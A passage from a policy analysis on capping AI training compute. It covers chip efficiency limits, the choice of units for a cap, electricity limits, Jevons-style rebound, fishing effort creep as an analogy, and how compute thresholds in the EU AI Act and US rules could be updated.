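| Five years on, at 26% a year | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 7.7 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Five years on, at 40% a year | 3.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 2.6 × 10²⁸ |

Four years of new chips raised the total only 2.3-fold at 16 bits, or 23 percent a year, which is below both measured rates. At 8 bits, they raised it fivefold, or 50 percent a year. Nvidia has evidently devoted much of the new chip to low-precision arithmetic, so the cap loosens most for developers who can train at low precision. The 4-bit column probably overstates the gain, because it assumes utilisation stays at 40 percent.

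A power cap may loosen even faster for running models than for training them. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, but this figure should be treated with caution. The company once claimed a 25-fold gain on some of this work for the B200, whose peak efficiency rose 62 percent. Epoch AI's *AI chips* provides better evidence. It estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips have faster memory and links, which matter a great deal for running agents. A lab with a fixed supply of power could therefore run many more AI researchers than the training figures suggest.

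If methods are improving quickly, better chips only slightly shorten the time a cap holds. The dangerous model that needs 20 times what the cap allows comes within reach after 2.7 years if methods improve threefold a year, or after 2.1 years if hardware also improves by 40 percent a year. If methods improve only twofold a year, the same hardware gain shortens the wait from 4.3 years to 2.9. If methods do not improve at all, hardware alone would take nine years.

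The larger effect is on research. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the same 20-fold gain takes 6.6 or 19 years if compute for experiments is frozen. Under a cap on electricity, that compute would grow as chips became more efficient. If compute for both experiments and training runs grows 40 percent a year, effective compute in the model grows at least 1.9-fold a year, and the gain takes under five years. So if a cap is expected to hold by limiting compute for research, a limit on computing speed would work better than a limit on power.

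### The physical ceiling

Energy efficiency cannot keep growing forever with the chips we know how to build. A processor computes by switching transistors and charging the wires between them, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

**k × T × ln 2 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules**

at room temperature, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature. A working transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times that to hold a bit reliably, and one arithmetic operation switches many transistors.

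Moving data often takes more energy than computing with it. In the chips examined in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a 16-bit operation took about 150 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules each), while fetching a single bit from main memory took about 5,000. Smaller transistors use less energy to switch, but a centimetre of wire takes about as much charge as it did 15 years ago. Engineers can shorten the wires or lower the voltage, but below a certain voltage the transistors no longer switch reliably.

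Their estimate adds the two costs:

**energy per operation = N × (Q + c × l × V²)**

N is the number of transistors switched, Q the heat from each switch, c the wire's capacitance per metre, l the length of wire per transistor and V the voltage. They put N between 30 and 3,000 for a 4-bit operation, and V between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. Their central estimate of the ceiling on efficiency is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 200 times what an H100 achieves after adjusting for precision. The uncertainty is large, and EPRI puts the plausible range at 50 to 1,000 times.

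Chipmakers have used up some of that room since. The 2.3-fold gain at 16 bits leaves room for about a 90-fold improvement. Based on Rubin's rated 4-bit speed, the remaining room is about 140-fold, after allowing for Epoch AI's estimate that a whole site draws 2.44 times as much power as its AI chips alone. Closing a 100-fold gap would take 14 to 20 years at the measured rates, and progress would probably slow well before the gap closed. Across computing as a whole, efficiency doubled every 1.6 years until 2000 and has doubled every 2.6 years since.

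The ceiling applies to conventional digital chips. Ho and colleagues leave out optical computing, analogue computing and reversible circuits. Reversible circuits recover energy instead of discarding it, so they can go below Landauer's limit. They are very hard to build at the scale of a processor, but a government that expects a cap to last for decades can't rule them out.

Drafters could keep an energy cap effective as conventional chips improve by setting it for chips at the efficiency ceiling. Limiting a 100-day run to 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits would then require a cap of about half a megawatt. That much power runs only a few hundred H100s, so the cap would at first be about 200 times stricter than intended.

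Nobody has worked out a comparable limit for algorithms. Researchers can estimate the lowest loss any model could reach, but they do not know the fewest operations needed to reach that loss or a given capability. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, it would improve 200-fold in under five years.

AI has contributed to chip design, but the published gains look modest so far. Google has used AlphaChip to arrange components on several generations of its AI chips, though outside researchers have disputed how much it improves on ordinary design software. AlphaEvolve, which sped up the training of a language model by 1 percent, also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit, and Google removed them from an upcoming chip. Neither case comes with a figure for energy saved. If AI does become a much better chip designer, hardware will reach its efficiency ceiling sooner, but the ceiling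 will not rise. Unlike better software, each new chip design also has to be manufactured before it can loosen a cap.

### What counts as a chip

How much the next generation of chips loosens a chip cap depends on the unit the drafters choose for the cap. Suppose a company may own the equivalent of 10,000 H100s and replaces them all with Rubins. The table uses NVIDIA's specifications to show how many Rubins the company may own under different units, and the resulting speed.

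| Unit of the cap | Limit | Rubins allowed | 8-bit speed, compared with 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, as sold | 10,000 | 10,000 | 8.8 times |
| Site power | 14 megawatts | 5,600 | 5.0 times |
| Pieces of silicon | 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.4 times |
| Total memory | 800 terabytes | 2,800 | 2.5 times |
| Total 16-bit speed | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 2,500 | 2.2 times |
| Speed multiplied by bits per number | 158 million | 1,130 | No change |

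Limiting the number of chips is the loosest rule, and the manufacturer can change what counts as a chip. Nvidia's Rubin has two large pieces of silicon in one package. According to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on data-centre hardware, Nvidia announced in 2025 that it would count each piece as a chip, which would have turned a rack of 72 chips into one of 144, but then went back to 72. Rubin Ultra, planned for late 2027, puts four pieces and a terabyte of memory in one package. A count can mislead even over a few months, as when shipments of Google's AI chips from Broadcom rose about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026 while their total computing power doubled.

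A cap in H100-equivalents avoids this only if it specifies the precision. A Rubin is worth four H100s at 16 bits and almost nine at 8 bits, so the 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored could mean four Rubins at 16 bits but only one at 8 bits. Leaving the precision open can also make a rule stricter than intended. Ansari describes the revoked US order's threshold for large clusters as 10²⁰ operations per second, plus fast networking. Reaching that speed takes about 50,000 H100s working at 8 bits, but only about 2,900 Rubins working at 4 bits.

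US export rules use the measure in the last row of the table, and it seems the best of these measures for training. It still doesn't include memory or links between chips, the things that made capacity for running agents grow faster than computing speed. A cap meant to limit the number of AI researchers would also need to limit memory bandwidth.

Drafters also have to decide which machines to exempt. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect a treaty to exempt ordinary processors and perhaps small sites, but warn that a state could link several sites of, say, 5,000 chips each for one covert training run. One of their remedies is to limit the connections between groups of chips instead of the number of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough to send out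 a model's answers but too slow for the updates that distributed training requires.

A cap in any of these units leaves developers free to train for longer. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s produce 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days and pass 10²⁶ after about ten months. Few developers train for that long today. EPRI cites a 2022 analysis which found that, instead of training for more than 14 or 15 months, a developer would do better to start later, with better chips and methods, and finish on the same day. In the simplest version of that argument, the longest run worth starting lasts 1/g years, where g is the combined yearly growth rate, in natural logarithms, of everything that improves in the meantime. If a cap on speed stopped hardware from improving, and methods improved only 1.6-fold a year, that would be about 26 months. The more a cap slows progress, the longer it makes sense to run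 the same chips. Barnett's monthly quota on operations also allows long runs, but it fixes in advance the total number of operations they can use.

### Where the power runs out

AI developers already face limits on electricity that no one designed as AI policy. Data centres use about 4 percent of US electricity, and utilities in Virginia and Texas have so many connection requests that they charge millions of dollars to study one, according to Quartz's *AI has a huge power problem. Solving it won't be easy*. In Europe, interface's *From Chips to Grids* points out that a cluster of 100 to 300 megawatts puts the same kind of load on a strained grid as a large industrial plant. Efficiency measures outside the chip can't ease these limits much. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* notes that AI labs already use very efficient sites, so they can't repeat the biggest past saving, which came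 from moving work out of wasteful company server rooms. Cooling and other building loads add only 10 to 30 percent to a modern AI site's consumption.

So far these limits have not stopped the growth. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and its *Trends in AI* reports that developers can build a gigawatt site in about two years. Much of the reason is that electricity costs little compared with chips. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 which cost $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Paying twice the usual price for power would raise the combined cost of the chip and its electricity by only 9 percent, so a developer can afford to build its own generators or go where power is available. Meta's planned site in Louisiana, for example, comes with three new gas plants.

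A county or state that forbids new data centres therefore mostly sends them elsewhere. The ban may delay a developer by months, which matters in a race, but the developer can install its chips at another site. Developers can also spread a training run across sites. Google trained its Gemini models in several metropolitan areas at once, and Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Developers would rather build one huge site while they can, because linking distant sites makes training less efficient and takes a lot of fibre-optic cable. But a rule that applies only above a certain size, like the 20 megawatts in the Sanders bill, would give them a reason to link smaller sites.

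A national moratorium would be harder to avoid. Epoch AI estimates that about 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Other countries could not quickly supply power for all the chips that would otherwise have gone to the United States, but they would have a strong incentive to try. OpenAI has already announced a site in the United Arab Emirates that may grow to 5 gigawatts. The moratorium might cause a delay of a few years, since new sites abroad would also need grid connections, but it would not cap AI as long as chips could leave the country.

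Only a limit that covered nearly every country would act as a cap, and it would still leave room for growth. AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If governments had frozen total capacity at that level, owners could still have replaced old chips with more efficient ones. Computing speed would then have grown by perhaps 26 to 40 percent a year, or faster for a while if the chips also switched to numbers with fewer bits. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter now grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a worldwide freeze on power would remove most of the growth in compute, provided inspectors could find the sites. Infrared cameras can detect the heat from large sites, but Ansari notes that inspectors cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by power use alone.

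## What happened to input limits in energy and fishing?

In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain was using up its cheap coal. Some people expected better engines to make the coal last longer, but he thought they would make it run out sooner. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption.

If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, ironmaking becomes more profitable and investors build more furnaces. Iron gets cheaper and customers buy more of it, until the extra furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improved ones save. In Scotland, the coal needed per ton of iron fell to less than a third of its old level while total consumption rose tenfold, so iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold. Steam engines became ten to fifteen times as efficient in under a century. Savery's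 early engine needed so much fuel that it was too expensive to run, so, as Jevons observed, it consumed no coal.

The Scottish figures don't show how much of the growth came from efficiency, since railways and factories would have needed more iron anyway. *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (Clark and Foster, 2001) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 called the argument about coal running out "over-strained and exaggerated". The narrower claim, that efficiency can raise consumption, is still discussed as the Jevons paradox.

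### How much of a saving comes back

The *rebound effect* is the part of an expected energy saving that people lose by using more. Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015), in *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, give the example of a new air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year. If its owner then uses one kilowatt-hour more, the rebound is 10 percent. Rebound is *direct* when the owner runs the air conditioner more, and *indirect* when the owner spends the money saved on something else that uses energy, such as a flight. *Economy-wide* rebound also includes effects on markets and growth, for example when lower demand makes fuel cheaper for everyone else. A rebound above 100 percent is called *backfire*, which is what Jevons described.

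Direct rebound depends on how strongly people respond to price. Let A be efficiency (units of service per unit of input) and P the price of the input, so that a unit of the service costs P/A. If a 1 percent fall in that cost raises demand by *e* percent, people buy an amount proportional to (P/A)^(−e). Dividing by A gives the input they use:

**input use = k × P^(−e) × A^(e − 1)**

Here k is a constant. If P stays the same, doubling efficiency cuts input use by 29% when e = 0.5, leaves it unchanged when e = 1, and raises it by 41% when e = 1.5.

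The formula assumes that the input is the only cost, but electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Over five years, it adds only about a tenth to the price of an H100, so halving the electricity the chip needs would lower the total cost of computing by less than 5 percent. Even at e = 1.5, people would then buy only about 7 percent more computing, and electricity use would fall by 46 percent. But newer chips also do more work per dollar, which raises demand much more than the electricity saving does. Better algorithms save both chips and electricity, so the formula suits them better.

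### Rebound in practice

Gillingham and colleagues reviewed the more reliable studies of driving and household electricity use. Most found direct rebound of 5 to 25 percent, and a few found as much as 40 percent. Indirect effects bring the total for consumers to perhaps 20 to 40 percent. After adding effects on fuel prices and economic growth, Gillingham and colleagues expect a total of no more than 60 percent in most cases, and they see no convincing evidence of backfire.

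Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies of whole economies and found higher rebound, averaging 58 percent in the 21 studies that used one common type of economic simulation and 71 percent in the 12 that used other methods. They conclude that rebound may eliminate more than half of the expected savings. One of the studies they trust most, which used American data from 1973 to 2016, found a rebound of about 100 percent within four years. In a more recent synthesis of 43 studies, household rebound averaged 41 to 52 percent, also above the earlier range.

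The dispute is largely about method. Gillingham and colleagues distrust simulations because the results depend on the modellers' assumptions, and they doubt that anyone can separate the effect of efficiency from that of economic growth in historical data. Brockway and colleagues acknowledge these problems but are impressed that such different methods all give large figures. Changing the assumptions could move the simulated rebound from about 12 percent to over 200 percent, so the averages deserve only modest confidence. Still, both reviews suggest that efficiency usually reduces energy use, but by less than engineers predict.

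Estimates of rebound also depend on which increases in use are counted. A government programme in Mexico helped households replace old appliances. New refrigerators cut electricity use by only 7 percent, and new air conditioners increased it. Gillingham and colleagues point out that the new machines may also have been larger or quieter, so people may have used them more for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

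Most of these figures come from mature markets, where people already drive and heat their homes about as much as they want. Demand for AI is probably more elastic, closer to the demand for iron in Jevons's day. But we can't infer its elasticity from the industry's growth, because spending on AI would probably have risen even if methods had not improved. The historical data on energy have the same problem.

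### What a cap changes

Popular accounts of the Jevons paradox usually assume that anyone can buy more of the input. Gillingham and colleagues show how much the supply matters. When people use less oil, its price falls and others buy some of what was saved. If demand has an elasticity of 0.4 and supply an elasticity of 1, about 30 percent of the saving comes back this way. With a demand elasticity of 0.6 and a supply elasticity of only 0.2, as much as 76 percent does. In the simplest version of their model,

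**rebound = demand elasticity / (demand elasticity + supply elasticity)**

The extreme case is a cap that everyone obeys and that keeps people from buying as much as they want. Supply then cannot respond to price at all, so the formula gives a rebound of exactly 100 percent, meaning that other users consume everything one user saves. Backfire is impossible because total use cannot rise above the cap.

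Output still rises. With input fixed at a level X, people produce A × X units of the service, and they can sell that many only if the price falls in proportion to (A × X)^(−1/e). One more unit of input would produce A more units at that price, so

**value of one more unit of input ∝ A^(1 − 1/e)**

The table shows what happens when efficiency doubles, as multiples of the starting level. The last two columns assume that the cap binds throughout.

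| Elasticity of demand | Input use without a cap | Output without a cap | Output under a cap | Value of one more unit of input under a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2 | 1.26 |

If demand is inelastic, a cap eventually stops limiting use as efficiency improves. Suppose a cap holds AI companies to half the compute they would otherwise buy, and e is 0.5. Once efficiency has quadrupled, they no longer want more than the cap allows. If efficiency triples each year, that takes about 15 months. Demand for food is also inelastic. American farms became far more productive, but people did not eat correspondingly more, and the share of Americans working in farming fell from 40 percent in 1900 to under 2 percent.

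A cap on chips can become more binding as efficiency improves, even as it limits AI capability less. If demand is elastic, each gain in efficiency makes companies want extra chips more, which gives them stronger reasons to lobby against the cap or smuggle chips. But if efficiency doubles, they can also produce twice as much with the chips they already have.

The same table shows why a cap on only some developers can look more successful than a cap on everyone. At e = 1.5, developers without a cap raise their output 2.83-fold when efficiency doubles, so the capped developers fall further behind even though their output has doubled.

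Carbon caps avoid this problem because the emissions they limit are themselves harmful. A steelworks that makes twice as much steel with the same emissions does no more damage to the climate, so efficiency can raise output without defeating the cap's purpose. Computation is not harmful in itself. An AI cap limits computation in order to limit what it produces, and efficiency increases that output even when the cap is met.

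### Boats that catch more fish

Fishing is a closer parallel. Many fisheries managers have limited the number of boats or the days they may spend at sea, although what they wanted to limit was the number of fish caught. They use a simple equation:

**catch = q × effort × density of fish**

Fishing effort might be days at sea or hooks set, and q, the *catchability*, measures how effective each unit is. Better equipment raises q. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, point out that managers who want boats to take a constant share of the stock must lower the effort limit in proportion to 1/q as q rises. Managers who limit the catch instead don't have to adjust the limit for changes in q.

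Much of the increase in q comes from equipment that managers do not count. Gains that official measures of effort miss are usually called *effort creep*. In an Australian prawn fishery, satellite navigation raised a boat's fishing power by 4 percent. Adding a plotter, which displays the boat's track on a chart, brought the gain to 7 percent in the first year and 12 percent by the third, as skippers learned to use it. In the 1950s, better radio communication roughly doubled the fishing power of Japanese purse seiners, boats that surround schools of fish with a net. *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* found from interviews with French, Danish and Basque fishers that crew size, the number of net drums and the length of net used each day may all substantially affect catches, though managers do not usually record them.

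The best-known estimate of how fast boats' fishing power grows comes from Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly, who reviewed 51 measurements in 2019. The average was 2 percent a year, according to the trade news site SeafoodSource. In a University of British Columbia announcement, Palomares said that a fleet of ten boats will have the fishing power of twenty in a generation, and that managers usually ignore this.

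The rate depends on how long a study lasts. According to Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (CPUE is the catch per unit of effort), Palomares and Pauly fitted

**creep in percent a year = 13.8 × (years covered)^(−0.511)**

This gives 4.3 percent for a study of 10 years, 2.5 percent for one of 28 years and 1.3 percent for one of 100. They think short studies give estimates that are too high because researchers tend to publish them just after an effective new device appears. Hoyle thinks the estimates from long studies are too low, because those studies miss equipment added to old boats and the knowledge that crews build up. Studies of AI progress have a similar weakness, since a few years around one breakthrough may be a poor guide to the long run.

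The table compares several estimates for fishing with two for AI training.

| What improved | Yearly gain | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing power, Palomares and Pauly's formula over 100 years | 1.3% | 54 years |
| Fishing power, the same formula over 28 years | 2.5% | 28 years |
| Fishing power, average in a 2014 review | 3.2% | 22 years |
| Tuna purse seiners in the waters of some Pacific island countries, 2006–2018 | 3–6% | 12 to 23 years |
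| All fisheries in the 20th century, including switches to better methods | 5% | 14 years |
| AI training methods, estimate from the NanoGPT speedrun | 60% | 18 months |
| AI training methods, threefold a year | 200% | 7.6 months |

At 2.5 percent a year, a fleet needs about 44 years to gain as much as AI developers gain in one year at threefold.

Even slow creep adds up. The Pacific island countries in the table sell tuna boats a limited number of fishing days, and by the end of those 12 years each day was equivalent to between 1.4 and 2 of the old ones. In the Indian Ocean, purse seiners use buoys, increasingly fitted with echo-sounders, to track floating devices that attract fish. A 2019 rule limits each boat to 300 active buoys, and the limit falls to 250 in 2026 and 225 in 2028. The average cut between 2019 and 2028 is about 3 percent a year, which is close to many estimates of creep,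 though the managers may or may not have had creep in mind.

Hoyle cites a study which found that the Dutch herring fisheries had almost no innovation, and so almost no creep, for more than 300 years because the law prevented it. This is a loose precedent for banning AI research. But a research ban would probably be harder to enforce, because a researcher can test a new algorithm on a few chips in private, while skippers could hardly have hidden new gear from everyone in port.

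### From effort to catch

Many governments now limit the catch itself, which is comparable to limiting what AI systems can do. They often keep some of the older rules too. Norway, for example, combines catch limits with restrictions on access and gear, according to Scherrer and Galbraith. They also report that regulation is improving the condition of most stocks that scientists assess. But those stocks supply only about half of the world's reported catch, and unassessed stocks are probably in worse shape.

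A catch limit solves the problem of creep only if managers know how many fish are left. They often estimate this from how much boats catch per day or per hook. If boats are getting better at catching fish, that rate can hold steady while the stock shrinks. For Indian Ocean bigeye tuna, a 2022 assessment that assumed no creep put the stock at 27 percent of its unfished size. Assuming creep of 1 percent a year lowered the estimate to 17 percent.

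Scientists still disagree about what rate of creep to assume. In 2020 an Indian Ocean working group could not agree on one for skipjack tuna, so the assessment used both 0 and 1.25 percent a year. Hoyle considers zero rarely plausible, yet several recent tuna assessments assumed it. Regulators who limited AI capability directly would also need to measure it reliably, and they would probably face similar disagreements.

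Under a weak limit, better gear can hide a decline in the fish population for years. In Scherrer and Galbraith's simulations, catchability (the share of the fish population caught per unit of fishing effort) rises 5 percent a year. Under weak regulation, catches level off for a time while profits rise and the fish population keeps falling. They compare regulators' task to a "Red Queen race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who must keep running to stay in the same place.

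### Where the comparison breaks down

Fishing depletes the stock it depends on. According to Saving Seafood (2019), the world's fishing fleet grew from 1.7 million to 3.7 million vessels between 1950 and 2015, and total engine power rose from 25 to 145 gigawatts. In most countries, the catch for a given amount of effort fell to a fifth of its 1950 level. Better equipment could not make up for the loss of fish. Fish may also learn to avoid hooks, and heavy fishing favours the ones that are hardest to catch. AI research has no similar stock to deplete, except perhaps the supply of easy ideas, so AI developers may not face the declining returns that held back the fishing fleet.

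Harm from overfishing also builds up gradually. A limit that is somewhat too loose still leaves more fish in the sea than no limit, and a stock can often recover if managers tighten the rules later. With AI, a single dangerous model may be enough to cause serious harm, so a cap that fails late could allow much more damage than a fishing limit that does the same.

Unlike fishing boats, AI systems also help to improve their own technology, since they already help to find better training methods. A trawler with good sonar catches more fish, but it does not help anyone design the next sonar.

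Unlike limits on fishing, a cap on total compute may slow the efficiency gains that weaken it, because AI developers make many of their own discoveries on the chips it would limit. Fishing limits did nothing to slow the development of satellite navigation or computers, which came from other industries.

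## Can a cap be lowered as fast as efficiency rises?

Fisheries managers who limit days at sea have to tighten the limit as boats improve. A government that caps training compute must do the same, but AI training methods improve much faster than boats. To keep a given capability out of reach, the government must lower the cap in proportion to every gain in algorithmic efficiency. If methods become three times as efficient, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP has to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A threshold that regulators revise in this way, by a fixed rule or after a review, is called an *adaptive threshold*.

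### The cost of waiting for a review

Scheduled reviews are the simplest design. Between reviews, the cap stays the same while developers can do more within it. If efficiency rises by a factor of *g* each year and *T* years pass between corrections, the amount they can do under the cap grows by a factor of g^T.

| Efficiency rises each year by | Review every 6 months | Every year | Every 2 years |
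|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 3-fold | 1.7-fold | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 10-fold | 100-fold |

The effect of this growth depends on how far the limit is below the computing a dangerous model needs. If that model needs 20 times the legal limit today and efficiency triples each year, developers could legally train it after 2.7 years, so a review at two years would be in time. If efficiency rises tenfold each year, they could legally train it after 16 months, eight months before the review. Regulators can also start with a lower limit. If efficiency triples each year, a limit set at a ninth of the intended ceiling would take two years to allow what the ceiling would allow today, but until then developers would face a stricter rule than regulators think necessary.

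A revised threshold also takes time to become law. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold through a *delegated act*, which changes details of a law without reopening the whole law. The European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and can extend that to six. If efficiency triples each year, a six-month delay lets the allowance grow by another 1.7-fold.

In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that Congress could speed up rulemaking in the United States by letting an agency issue a rule first and take public comments afterwards. They also cite a survey that found federal agencies were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear deadline.

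Heim and Koessler (2024) recommend checking at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating. If each check led to a prompt correction, the allowance would grow only 1.2-fold between checks if efficiency rose threefold a year, and about 1.5-fold if it rose tenfold. But an invention as important as the transformer could use up much of a 20-fold margin at once, so regulators would also need the power to act between checks.

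### Writing the decline into the law

A law could instead lower the limit automatically each year:

**limit after t years = starting limit / g^t**

Such an index keeps tightening the cap even when nobody acts, so anyone who wants it looser has to persuade the government to intervene. If the cap depends on reviews instead, it loosens when the regulator is short of staff or under pressure.

Choosing *g* is difficult because the estimates that best fit a cap on every developer range from about twofold to sixfold a year, and any error compounds. After five years, a law that assumes threefold would set a limit 7.6 times stricter than its drafters intended if the true rate was twofold, and 32 times looser if it was sixfold. A cap may also slow the research that raises efficiency, in which case using a rate measured before the cap took effect would tighten it too quickly.

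An index works better with reviews than alone, and the reviews then only have to correct the error in the assumed rate. If the index is based on efficiency rising threefold a year but efficiency rises tenfold, the allowance grows 11-fold in two years, compared with 100-fold without the index.

### Counting effective compute

Drafters could avoid choosing a rate by stating the limit in effective compute, such as 10²⁵ FLOP at 2023 efficiency. Pistillo and colleagues compare this to adjusting prices for inflation. As with a limit on perplexity, the largest legal run would shrink automatically as methods improved. If developers measured their efficiency accurately and reported it honestly, the government would never have to revise the number.

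Heim and Koessler advise regulators not to use effective compute for now. Someone would have to choose the test that defines efficiency and decide whether to apply it before or after fine-tuning. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP in advance from the model's design and the amount of training text, but can measure efficiency reliably only once the model exists. This delay is a serious weakness in a ban, because developers need to know before a run whether it is legal.

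Checking the figure might also require access to trade secrets, and publishing it could show competitors how far a company's methods have advanced. A company could make its model do badly on the chosen test so that its methods look less efficient. Heim and Koessler still consider effective compute promising and think companies can already use it internally. They write that it could become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance if researchers agree on a standard set of benchmarks.

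### Following the largest models

A threshold can also be set relative to the largest training run to date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), a forecast for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimates how many models fixed and relative thresholds would cover. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Models covered | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% interval for 2028 |
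|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ FLOP, running total | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP, running total | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models that year | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The bottom row stays steady largely because of the method. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute for training and divided it among models according to their size relative to the largest one, using proportions from 2017 to 2023. If those proportions hold, the number of models near the frontier barely changes, however fast compute grows. The actual numbers of models near the frontier from 2020 to 2023 were 7, 19, 16 and 11.

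A fairly stable count of covered models suits reporting duties, because an agency with a fixed staff can concentrate on the newest and largest models. But a model can fall below a relative threshold because someone trains a larger one, even though it is no less dangerous than before. Kumar and Manning point out that the choice of threshold depends partly on whether a model's risk comes from the compute used to train it or from its position relative to the frontier.

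A ban defeats its own purpose if its limit rises with the largest training run. Suppose a law forbids any run more than twice as large as the largest so far. Ten legal runs, each double the last, would raise the limit about a thousandfold. If the law instead set the limit at a tenth of the largest run, nobody could legally set a new record, so the limit would stay fixed and would restrict AI less as efficiency improved, like any other fixed cap. If the law applied only in some countries, developers elsewhere would keep raising the limit.

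### Acting on test results

Regulators could also lower a threshold when tests find a dangerous ability in a model below it. One study in the European Commission's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes identifying the most capable models by combining results from varied benchmarks into a single measure of capability. The AI Act already lets the Commission impose the stricter duties on an individual model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

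Tests measure a model's danger more directly than a FLOP count does, but their results are harder to trust. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a question can alter a model's answers, that developers can choose favourable tests, and that testers struggle to prove a model lacks an ability.

Late test results do limited harm when crossing the threshold only brings extra duties, because the developer can take on those duties once the results arrive. Under a ban, by the time a test shows that a model is dangerous, someone has already trained it legally. Regulators would therefore have to act on weaker warning signs and set the cap some margin below the level that worries them. If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold margin gives them about two years.

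### What regulators have done with their powers

Several governments foresaw that their thresholds would need updating, but gave the power to do it to different bodies.

| Law or rule | General threshold | Who could change it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | In force, number unchanged |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in January 2025 |
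| California's SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | A new state agency | Vetoed in 2024 |
| US AI diffusion rule of 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Bureau of Industry and Security | Rescinded in 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | In force, first review due by January 2027 |

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but only the legislature can change it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

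The diffusion rule would have restricted exports of the most advanced models. It tied its threshold to open models by exempting any closed model less powerful than the best model whose weights anyone could download. This made sense for an export rule, because withholding a model achieves little when foreign buyers can download a better one. If a ban on dangerous capability had the same exemption, one developer could make comparable models legal for everyone else by releasing its model's weights.

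None of these governments has yet used its power to update a general threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" but sets no deadline. The version on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, current to 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵, even though the EU had just amended other parts of the Act.

The Commission has considered changing the compute threshold for more than a year. In July 2025 it planned to brief member states on an update, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to an update, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory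 threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

Most of the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in another study from the Commission's collection, proposed regular reviews and, according to Ansari, recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. The Commission has already raised a related threshold. Its draft guidelines suggested that a model trained with about 10²² FLOP might count as general-purpose, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the texts by the law firm Orrick. The final guidelines use 10²³.

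Regulators have good reasons to raise a threshold that only triggers duties. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before its enforcement powers began in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of that year is 77 models above 10²⁵, or about two per employee, though not all of them will be on sale in the EU.

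Heim and Koessler describe a dilemma in adjusting a compute threshold as efficiency improves. Better methods make models below the threshold more capable, which is a reason to lower it. But they also let more small companies and universities train models of a given capability, which is a reason to raise it so that the rules don't burden more and more of them. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. It can fall more slowly, or even rise, if society gets better at defending itself against a given capability.

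That argument is weaker for a ban on a capability that nobody knows how to defend against. The European experience also suggests that a treaty council might struggle to keep tightening the limits in such a ban, since a regulator with the legal power to change a threshold has taken more than a year to decide, under pressure to relax it. The comparison isn't exact, because a council set up to prevent superintelligence would have a different purpose and could amend its limits with few parties involved.

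### Compute spent while the model runs

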